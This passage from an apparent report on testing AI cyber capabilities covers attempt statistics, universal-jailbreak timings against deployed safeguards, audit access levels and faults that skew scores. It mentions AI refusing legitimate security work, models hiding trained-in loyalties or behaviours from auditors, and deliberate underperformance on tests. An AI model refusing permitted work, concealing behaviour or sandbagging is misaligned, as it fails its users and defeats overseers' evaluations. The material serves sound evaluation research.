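The experiment was also small and fairly easy by current standards. It used 36 test challenges from a competition for high school students and a model that is now old. A model that already solves nearly every challenge has no room for a 40% gain. The result is better as evidence that improvement can take little compute than as an estimate of how much an attacker could improve a 2026 model.

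In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei and colleagues give two reasons to expect such improvement in cyber. Attackers usually know at once whether an attempt worked, so they can easily see which changes to the agent help. The potential profit also justifies the effort, since ransomware alone brings in over $1 billion a year. The paper describes a bubble of risk around each model, whose size depends on how freely other people can modify the model. If so, a test at release measures only one point inside the bubble, and evaluators need to account for the attacker's computing budget and keep their assessments up to date. The paper adds that US negligence law considers whether a risk was foreseeable, and that a cheap, easy modification is easier to foresee than a difficult one.

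This argument seems sound, though a developer's options after a new assessment depend on how it released the model. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can tighten the safeguards. It can't recall an open-weight model, so a worrying result would mainly be useful for warning defenders.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a probability p of succeeding each time it attempts a task, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is therefore

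1 − (1 − p)^k

Even a model that rarely succeeds on a single attempt is likely to succeed at least once if someone tries often enough. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success (p = 0.2), the chance that ten attempts (k = 10) all fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one success is about 89%.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
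|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Nearly 100% |

Evaluators have used quite different values of k, the number of attempts per task. Wei and colleagues list 3 attempts for the public CTF set Cybench, 12 for OpenAI's o3, and 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, the same model would have a 14% chance of solving it at least once in 3 attempts, 46% in 12, and 79% in 30.

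Testers don't know p and have to estimate it from their runs. If they simply put the observed success rate into the formula, the answer will on average be too low. Wei and colleagues instead use an estimator that is common in tests of code-writing models. If n runs produced c successes, it gives the chance that k runs drawn at random from those n include at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

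C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 2 successes in 10 runs and k = 5, this formula gives 78%, while the simpler formula with p = 0.2 gives 67%.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and that p describes a single task. If a model always solves two tasks in a suite of ten and never solves the other eight, its average success rate is 20%. After ten attempts at every task, it has still solved only 20% of them, whereas using 20% as p would give 89%. Repeated attempts at a single task can also fail to help if the model misunderstands the target in the same way every time. The calculations can also underestimate success when one attempt leaves behind progress that the next can use.

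Whether an attacker can retry depends on the target. Wei and colleagues distinguish between environments that an attacker can reset and those that keep a memory of what happened. Someone analysing a copy of a program on their own computer can fail a thousand times without anyone noticing, so the relevant measure is the chance of at least one success. A live system may lock accounts, block addresses or increase its logging after a failed attempt, which makes the next attempt harder. Wei and colleagues assume a single attempt for these systems, so the relevant measure is p, the chance that one attempt succeeds.

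Many real cases fall somewhere between the two. An attacker with a hundred similar targets may need to breach only one. Each target still faces a risk of about p, but the attacker's chance of breaching at least one is closer to 1 − (1 − p)^100, as long as early failures don't alert the other targets.

Retrying also uses tokens that could have gone into one longer attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares the two approaches on general computing tasks in a terminal. With a total of 10 million tokens, models solved an average of 66% of tasks in one long run, and 72% when the tokens were split across ten short runs and any success counted. Splitting raised the average only at the larger token budgets, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with it. The comparison didn't include cyber tasks, so the best split for those may be different.

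### How much could be chance?

Ten attempts each were too few to rank GPT-5.5, with 2 successes on The Last Ones, against the first version of Mythos Preview, with 3. A confidence interval shows why. A 95% interval comes from a method that, over many repeated experiments, captures the true success rate 95% of the time. The textbook method takes the observed rate p̂ from n attempts and calculates

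p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This approximation works well with thousands of results but poorly with ten. The table compares it with two methods designed for counts of successes and failures.

| Result | Textbook interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 2 of 10 | −5% to 45% | 6% to 51% | 3% to 56% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% |
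| 12 of 12 | 100% to 100% | 76% to 100% | 74% to 100% |

The textbook interval for 2 of 10 includes impossible negative rates. Constantin reports a result of 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and the textbook interval for that result has zero width, which would mean that twelve runs had established the true rate exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn about both problems in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the textbook formula.) In their simulations, 95% textbook intervals captured the true rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 results, and less often with fewer. The exact interval captures the true rate often enough but is wider than necessary, so they prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one.

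Another common method, the bootstrap, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the existing results, and it also works poorly with few results. In simulations with 15 results, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that nominally 95% intervals contained the true rate about 69% of the time with the bootstrap and about 96% with Wilson's method.

The intervals for 2 of 10 and 3 of 10 successes overlap almost completely under any of these methods. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, a Bayesian comparison of the kind Bowyer and colleagues recommend gives a probability of about 68% that the model with 3 successes is really better. For 6 of 10 against 3 of 10, the probability that the model with 6 is better is about 90%, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

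Distinguishing true success rates of 20% and 30% would take about 290 attempts per model, by the usual standards of a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A long range run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $85, so 290 runs would cost about $25,000 per model. Large differences need far fewer runs. If one model failed all ten of its attempts and another succeeded in all twelve, that would be enough to tell them apart, because the exact 95% confidence interval for the first model's success rate ends at 31% and the second's starts at 74%.

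Repeating the same tasks removes only some of the uncertainty in a score. Each expert-level CTF score is probably based on 105 attempts, but they cover only 21 tasks. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information about how a model would do on new tasks than single attempts at 105 different tasks would. Bowyer and colleagues found that uncertainty intervals are too narrow when they ignore this grouping.

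A small number of test runs can easily miss rare successes. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 90% chance of failing all of ten runs, yet an attacker who can try a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a tool for ending tests early that saved 57–97% of planned runs in trials on public benchmarks. According to the paper, stopping early is most dangerous when successes are rare, because a single success may be what the test is meant to find. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

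### What a usable report states

Beyond the model version and the state of its safeguards, a reader needs several details to interpret a score:

- **The counts.** "3 of 10" is more useful than "30%", because the reader can work out the uncertainty. For a suite, the report should give the number of tasks as well as the number of attempts at each.
- **What counts as success.** An average over single attempts and the chance of at least one success in ten can differ enormously. The report should also state whether every attempt started with a fresh target.
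- **The budget and the trend at the cap.** Ideally the report includes a curve of success against tokens. At a minimum, it should state whether performance was still rising when the run stopped.
- **The elicitation.** This includes which tools the agent had, how much effort went into improving the set-up, and whether anything told the agent when it had succeeded.

The report should also state what kind of attacker the budget represents. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* points out that results at low budgets are informative about attackers with few resources, and results at high budgets about those with many.

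Wei and colleagues suggest raising the limits on attempts and interactions until the score stops rising, and showing that it has. This is a good standard where testers can meet it, but outside testers often have little time, and on AISI's cyber tasks none of the ten models' scores had levelled off at 50 million tokens. AISI is working on ways to forecast performance at large token budgets from runs with smaller ones. Until those methods work, testers should report a score that was still rising at the cap as a minimum, and state the budget used.

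## How are the safeguards of a deployed model tested?

Determined testers can usually get prohibited help from a deployed model. By December 2025, AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. A company therefore learns very little from the fact that a bypass exists, so testers try to measure how much work is needed to find one and how much harmful help it unlocks.

### Stating what the safeguards should prevent

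The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends that developers start with a written requirement. For example, if a company's usage policy forbids malicious cyberattacks, the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. The requirement should also name the attackers the developer has in mind and state any assumptions about them. The developer then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the overall case is good enough. The institute wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or at least review it.

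A test may cover only some of a deployed model's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several layers on top of refusal training. Fast classifiers pick out messages about cybersecurity, and a second model reads those messages and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI also reviews suspicious accounts and may suspend them. A misuser has to get past all these layers, whereas a tester may face only the model's own refusals.

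*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could turn a requirement into a testable claim, in this case that an AI assistant with its safeguards in place does not pose more than a set level of expected harm. The assumed attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The testers should be more skilled than this novice on average, have at least the same resources, and earn substantial payments for getting past the safeguards. If the testers struggle, novices will presumably struggle more, but the same result would be much weaker evidence of how a well-funded criminal group would fare.

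### Counting refusals

The simplest measure is the share of harmful requests that a system refuses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for Astra. Attacker models wrote the test prompts and were instructed to get past earlier GPT models, so the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol (59%) and GPT-5.5 (57%) partly reflect the choice of prompts. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to resist one attacker. The test excluded the classifiers and other production safeguards, so the full product should block more.

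Repeated attempts matter here too. If each prompt has an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who sends ten has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's multi-turn test accounts for this by letting the attacker adapt to the model's answers and passing the model only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts.

The usual measure of a filter is recall, the share of harmful cases it catches. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 80.6% of cyber cases and 94.8% of biology cases on test sets the company had deliberately made difficult.

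A system could score perfectly on all these measures by refusing everything, so testers also need to know how often it refuses legitimate requests. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, measured both kinds of refusal in biology tests described in the same card. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 99% of the benign ones. Astra refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%, so it was safer but blocked nearly five times as many benign requests.

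Companies do not report these figures in a consistent way. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed method for judging whether safeguards are effective. It recommends shared benchmarks, with wrongful refusals reported alongside them. The same problem arises in cyber. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 complied with the company's cyber policy 92.8% of the time in a test using difficult conversations from real use, which included both legitimate and disallowed requests. This figure doesn't show whether the model's mistakes were mostly harmful answers or unnecessary refusals.

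### Hours until a bypass, and how far it reaches

Testers can measure more directly how much the safeguards hinder an attacker by recording how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. This is a bypass that works across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each one. The table gives AISI's published results, including those in OpenAI's system cards.

| System | Type of misuse | Expert time to a universal bypass | Was it fixed? |
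|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes | Not stated |
| Unnamed system, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | OpenAI made changes, which AISI could not verify |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round | OpenAI mitigated the reported bypasses, but AISI expected to find similar ones |

The rise from 10 minutes to over 7 hours shows that developers can make bypasses much harder to find. But AISI describes biological misuse as one of the most heavily defended areas, and it often found bypasses for other kinds of request much more easily. More capable models weren't reliably better protected. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in its robustness. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much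 effort developers put into their defences.

The GPT-5.5 bypass worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check the final set-up because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI also reports that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other external testing campaigns, but this doesn't confirm that the updates stopped AISI's bypass.

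The six-hour figure is also a single observation. Another team might have needed two hours or twenty, and AISI's two biology results show how much the time can vary between systems. A novice would probably need far longer than an expert to find the same bypass, but may not need to find it if someone has already shared it.

A jailbreak is more dangerous if the model keeps its skills when jailbroken. OpenAI measured this for the best universal jailbreak found by its automated search against GPT-5.6 Sol. With blocking switched off, the jailbreak hardly weakened the model, which solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them, though the 0% applies only to this jailbreak.

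### From hours to risk

Whether six hours is a lot depends on what the attacker wants to do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that a developer needs thresholds for such measurements before using them to guide a decision about release. Clymer and colleagues propose an "uplift model" for this purpose, which converts the testers' time into an estimate of harm.

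Evaluators start with a set of harmful requests that represent the steps toward causing harm. Each tester tries to get useful answers to them, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The scores give a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards. Account bans would keep interrupting the work, so in the main test evaluators only record when a ban would have occurred and add a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban.

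Suppose an attacker makes Q requests a day, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days. The model assumes that

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

where p_with(t) and p_without(t) are the chances that an attempt succeeds after t days, with and without safeguards. In other words, safeguards leave the attacker's eventual chance of success unchanged but make it take longer to reach. The expected harm per year is then

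R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The uplift is the harm with the protected assistant minus the harm if nobody had deployed it.

In an invented example, 100 attackers each make one attempt a year, and those who stay long enough to finish have a 10% chance of success. With an AI assistant without safeguards, finishing takes 20 days, 40 attackers stay that long, and 4 succeed on average. Safeguards add 30 days, so only 10 attackers stay for the full 50 days, and 1 succeeds on average. With no AI assistant, finishing takes 80 days, 5 attackers stay, and the average is 0.5 successes. The safeguards therefore cut the assistant's uplift from 3.5 extra successes a year to 0.5.

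The example also shows why universal bypasses are worrying. If each request needed its own bypass, the extra time would grow with every request. With a universal bypass, an attacker spends the six hours only once, which would hardly discourage someone prepared to spend 20 days.

The model fits some cyber threats poorly. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and note that representative requests are hard to choose when there are many routes to harm. They also assume that attacks take weeks, which gives the developer time to respond. In one of their simulations, risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month deadline for fixing the problem was short enough. They leave open the question of faster threats. GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest cyber range in about five hours, so a month would be far too long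 for some cyberattacks.

### When nobody finds a bypass

Four private organisations tested Astra's safeguards before its release, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The criteria required a jailbreak to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies prohibit while preserving the model's ability to do the task. Unlike ordinary attackers, the testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. Their failure is therefore stronger evidence that the safeguards work than a failure by outsiders with access only to the product.

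Even so, four failures are fairly weak evidence that a bypass is hard to find. If each team had an independent 50% chance of finding a qualifying bypass, all four would still fail one time in 16. OpenAI did find new jailbreaks in its own searches that produced help with exploit development, and it says it put mitigations in place. A failed attempt shows only that particular people, with a particular amount of time and access, did not get past one version of the system. After release, many more people will be looking for a bypass.

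Results also go out of date when the provider changes its filters. A change can block an old bypass or open a new one, and providers sometimes relax their safeguards on purpose because they block too much legitimate work. In the GPT-5.5 case, the version that AISI broke was already out of date at launch. Clymer and colleagues propose that testers keep working throughout deployment, perhaps through a bounty programme, and that the developer be required to restrict access if it can't repair the safeguards in time. This seems the right approach for any product whose protections change every few weeks. At a minimum, a published result should give the date and the version of the safeguards.

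### Legitimate security work

Because cyber knowledge is dual-use, it is often unclear which requests a system should refuse. Even a working exploit can help defenders by proving that a flaw is serious enough to fix first. Whether the work is defence or attack depends on who owns the target and whether they agreed to it, and the model usually can't check either. Advisers to OpenAI recommended that much authorised vulnerability research on the user's own systems, open-source software or laboratory environments stay available. They thought some advanced defensive work might be too sensitive for general release but should remain open to verified defenders.

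OpenAI compared results for Astra under ordinary access and under Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders. The results show how much the type of access affects the score.

| Type of task | Completed with ordinary access | Completed with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The model can clearly do most of these tasks, so the safeguards explain most of the difference. Ordinary access looks almost perfectly protected if the tester labels exploit creation as harmful, but the same result is a near-total failure to help defenders if the tester labels it as legitimate. Astra also can't have a single safeguard score, because its two groups of customers effectively have different products. The GovAI report recommends separate results for each major form of access for this reason.

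OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Even a small error rate can affect many people, because legitimate users probably far outnumber attackers. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 users that includes 100 attackers, a filter that caught 80% of the attackers and wrongly stopped 1% of everyone else would stop 80 attackers and 999 legitimate users. A low rate of wrongful refusals may therefore still seriously hinder defenders.

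### Models that anyone can download

Most of this testing assumes that the developer controls the system. Users of an open-weight model can train its refusals away, which AISI reports is cheap, and can switch off any separate monitoring. The developer can't patch users' copies afterwards. Evaluators can still measure the time to a bypass, but a long time offers little reassurance if users can remove the protection. They should generally judge such a release by what the model can do without safeguards, and by how well society could cope with that.

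A possible exception is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns the harmful skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises an October 2026 study of this approach in open-weight protein models. The filtering was effective and selective, but its effect did not necessarily last if the user trained the model further. Filtering may also be harder in cyber, where a model learns much of what an attacker needs from the same material that teaches it to write and repair software.

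## What do testers miss without access to the model's internals?

Nearly all the results described so far came from black-box tests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case that outside testers need more access. Newer experiments support much of its argument, but they also show that examining a model's internals doesn't guarantee a better test.

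### Why outputs may not be enough

A language model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. If a model behaves dangerously on one request in a million, a tester who samples 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of seeing it happen, yet it would happen about ten times a day on a service that handles 10 million requests daily. If n random tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Ten thousand clean tests therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 0.03%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day on the same service.

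Even that limit holds only if the test inputs resemble those in real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses models whose behaviour depends on a feature that is rare in testing and common after release. Black-box tests provide little information about the risk from such models. Misuse is an extreme example, because the attacker chooses the inputs. OpenAI similarly cautioned that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra doesn't show the model is reliable across settings.

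Better search methods can help testers find rare, severe behaviour. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents one that needs only prompts and responses, and that also estimates how often such behaviour would occur under a stated mix of prompts. It worked on ten open-weight and two frontier models, but the estimates varied substantially with the mix, so someone still has to decide which mix represents real use.

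Black-box results also depend on the tester's ingenuity, because people mostly find the failures they think to look for. With white-box access, a program can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and use this to search for failures. Casper and colleagues note that such searches find failures people would probably never find themselves, including some triggered by text that looks like gibberish.

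Some behaviour may stay hidden even from a determined tester. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to favour a particular party under certain conditions. Automated black-box audits couldn't reliably tell these models from ordinary ones unless the auditor knew which party was favoured. When the auditor also knew the conditions that triggered the loyalty, human readers found it in 40–70% of conversations, depending on the model. However, the smallest ordinary model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so even knowing both the party and the conditions didn't always make it possible to tell a loyal model from an ordinary one.

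White-box tools don't necessarily work better than black-box ones. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid confessing to it. They then gave an AI investigator different tools and counted how often it identified the behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best black-box tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones, and one white-box tool lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

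These figures partly reflect the investigator, a fairly small model that often used the evidence from its tools poorly. The best black-box tools also controlled the raw format of the conversation, which a customer of a chat product usually can't do. Their advantage largely disappeared on the models hardest to audit. The two experiments, neither of which measured cyber skills, therefore give good evidence that black-box tests miss hidden behaviour, but weaker evidence that current white-box tools reliably find it.

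### What each further form of access adds

Charnock and colleagues separate access into three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. A company can be generous with one and strict with another.

Even black-box access varies. Testers can more easily distinguish refusal from inability if they have a version of the model without refusal training or can read the model's written reasoning. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report that AISI could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models in one set of tests, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record, because models can do more without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that Astra's ability without written reasoning is in line with an AISI estimate, based on mathematics, of tasks that take a person 30 minutes.

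Grey-box access can make some measurements much more precise. If a model gives the correct one-word answer to a security question 30% of the time, a tester who can read the model's probabilities can see this in one query, whereas a tester who can only sample answers needs about 80 queries to estimate it to within ten percentage points. Reading probabilities helps much less on a cyber range, where success depends on thousands of words and commands. Further training is probably more useful there, because it can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't. Grey-box testers may also see the safety filters' verdicts, as the private testers of Astra's safeguards did.

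White-box access lets testers compare what a model writes with what it represents internally. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case in which the model refused a legitimate research request and gave a confusing reason. Researchers suspected that the reason was a false excuse. They found that internal features linked to harmful and deceptive requests were already active while the model was reading the prompt, and they saw no separate signs of concealment in its explanation, so the refusal seemed genuine. A cyber tester could use the same approach when a model declines a task or suddenly gives up on it. But Anthropic was examining its own model, and outside testers might not be able to do this in a short visit.

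Testers could answer other questions if they knew how the developer made and tested the model. For example, a tester who could search Astra's training data could check whether it contained the older vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, which the model may have memorised. The developer's own test results would also help outside testers spot a badly configured agent.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into three access levels.

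| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with written reasoning, versions without refusal training, and filters that testers can switch off | Mostly basic, such as the topics excluded from training, but with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds output probabilities, further training on the tester's data, and filter verdicts | Adds detailed internal test methods and tool settings | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
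| AL3 | Adds full internals, custom training objectives, and the filters themselves | Adds the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

The levels are a guide, and a company may mix them. More of one dimension can partly make up for less of another. For example, a tester who can see output probabilities needs fewer samples, which saves time. But Charnock and colleagues don't think one dimension can fully replace another, because some hidden flaws would be very hard to find from outputs even with complete information about the training data.

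In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought companies could already provide AL2 safely. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed model. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published the same month, found that outsiders often had only black-box access and that developers decided whether to grant even that.

### How long testers get

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, which applies to the most advanced models, calls for access to the version with the fewest safeguards and, "as appropriate", to the model's written reasoning and internal activity. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests, for most test methods and serious risks.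 Outside evaluators should get adequate access and time on the same terms.

Testers have often had much less time. The blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists published testing periods, including these.

| Model | Outside tester | Reported testing time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
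| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio (biology tests) | 8 days |

The list may be unrepresentative because it relies on research by an AI model, which the blogger spot-checked, and because many companies publish no testing times. However, Charnock and colleagues also report access of about a week for Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Three working days is less than a sixth of the EU's example. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

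With so little time, testers mostly have to rely on tasks and agents they have already built. They can find obvious weaknesses, but they may not be able to adapt the agent to a new model or rerun a test that broke. A low score after three days is therefore much weaker evidence than the same score after a month. A longer period also has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model while outsiders test it.

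Testers may also not receive the model at all. AISI can't legally compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026, the FT reported that Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1, a major model, without giving it to AISI first (TNW, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Later that month, there were reports that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI has since published results for GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, so it hasn't lost access altogether.

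Access can also come with conditions. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, and non-public answers about risk. In return, OpenAI had the legal right to review the report and block conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

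### The case for black-box testing

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and lists several advantages. The tester observes how the system actually behaves, the same test works on models with different designs, and the developer takes fewer security risks. Black-box access is also arguably well suited to testing for cyber misuse, because most people who try to misuse a hosted model can only send it inputs and read its outputs. A tester with the same access is therefore measuring the most relevant threat. A weakness that only someone with the weights could find may have little practical importance while the weights stay secret.

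Casper and colleagues argue that white-box testing is better at finding problems even in a system that the public can only use as a black box. Researchers created some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then transferring them. Also, a handful of testers may have only a week, while thousands of misusers can keep trying for months. Deeper access helps the testers make up some of the difference.

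This reply is persuasive for safeguard tests but weaker for capability tests of a hosted model, because a tester with the safeguards switched off already has an advantage over an ordinary attacker. Some companies let customers train hosted models on their own data, and testers of those products need to be able to do the same.

Giving testers deeper access carries serious security risks. Output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. A dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to carry out an attack. Evaluators who work for several companies may accidentally pass on trade secrets. The developer's staff also have to spend time supervising evaluators. For a model with dangerous cyber skills, a leak during testing could do more harm than the test prevents.

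Developers can reduce these risks without refusing access. They can let testers run approved analyses through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers, or bring testers into a secure facility, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred on-site testing but considered it unfeasible at the time, so they concentrated on protecting remote tests with secure hardware and contracts. Casper and colleagues think precautions could lower the risk from auditors to about the level posed by a company's own employees. That seems plausible for a few well-vetted testers, though designing an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open research problem.

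### Released and stolen weights

Attackers who have a model's weights can retrain it and run it without safeguards for as long as they like, so the argument that attackers have only black-box access doesn't apply to them. Under the EU Code, evaluators should at least match the ability of relevant misusers to draw out a model's capabilities. A test that uses only prompts can't meet that standard for a model whose weights will be public. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, less than $36 of computing greatly improved an open-weight hacking agent, which suggests that such a test can miss much of what attackers could achieve.

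AISI compared open and closed models in July 2026 to estimate how long defenders have before abilities similar to those of closed models become available without safeguards. On its narrow tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On the cyber ranges, its performance was closer to that of Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

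The range result is less certain because AISI has fewer ranges than narrow tasks, and the open models might have done slightly better with a set-up designed for them. AISI also warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, whose system card OpenAI published in September 2026, an open-weight model with similar cyber skills would arrive between January and April 2027.

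A black-box test of a closed model's capabilities can give defenders early warning of what open models may soon be able to do. The results of its safeguard tests don't help with this, because refusals on OpenAI's servers don't restrain a different model running on an attacker's computer. If the closed model were stolen, defenders would lose even the short delay before open models catch up, because the thief would have the frontier model itself.

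### Which cyber questions can black-box tests answer?

Black-box tests are very good at showing that a model can do something. When GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's hardest range, nobody needed to examine its internals to conclude that it had the necessary skills. These tests can also compare models under the same conditions, estimate what a successful attempt costs, and measure how long a particular expert needs to get past a hosted product's safeguards. For that last measurement, testers with black-box access have close to the same access as an attacker.

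Black-box tests are much worse at showing that something is absent than that it is present. A model that fails every task may lack the skill, may need a better agent or more training, or may be underperforming deliberately. Reading the model's written reasoning and testing a version without refusals can narrow down the explanations, but can't establish which is right. Black-box tests also can't rule out a rare trigger that makes a model write insecure code for one particular customer, or establish the most that someone could get from released weights. White-box tools can't yet guarantee answers to these questions either, but being able to train the model further would make a negative result considerably more convincing.

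Once a model has shown dangerous skills, the remaining uncertainty is mostly about its safeguards. Outsiders can test the safeguards as an attacker would, but they will learn more in a short testing period if they can see which requests each layer blocked and which it missed.

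## When is a score wrong about the model?

A score can be wrong even when the testers allowed many attempts and a large budget. An agent may find the answer online, which an automatic grader records as an ordinary success, or refuse a task it could have solved, which the grader records as an ordinary failure. The same test can contain some faults that raise the score and others that lower it.

| Fault | Effect on the score | Typical sign in the record | Check |
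|---|---|---|---|
| Answer seen in training | Too high | A correct answer with no work leading to it | Withhold the files, or use fresh tasks |
| Shortcut | Too high | Searches for the solution, or actions outside the target | Compare the agent's route with the intended one |
| Weak grader | Usually too high | A pass without the required exploit | Mark a sample by hand |
| Extra starting access | Too high | Early steps missing | Have a person start from the agent's position |
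| Refusal | Too low | Apologies, warnings, or a sudden stop | Count refusals separately, or test a version without refusal training |
| Broken task or weak tools | Too low | Repeated error messages, or failure by every model | Have a person solve the task with the agent's tools, then repair and rerun |
| Early cut-off | Too low | Useful progress just before the limit | Rerun a sample with a higher limit |
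| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | Possibly none | Train the model on examples of the task |

### Answers the model has already seen

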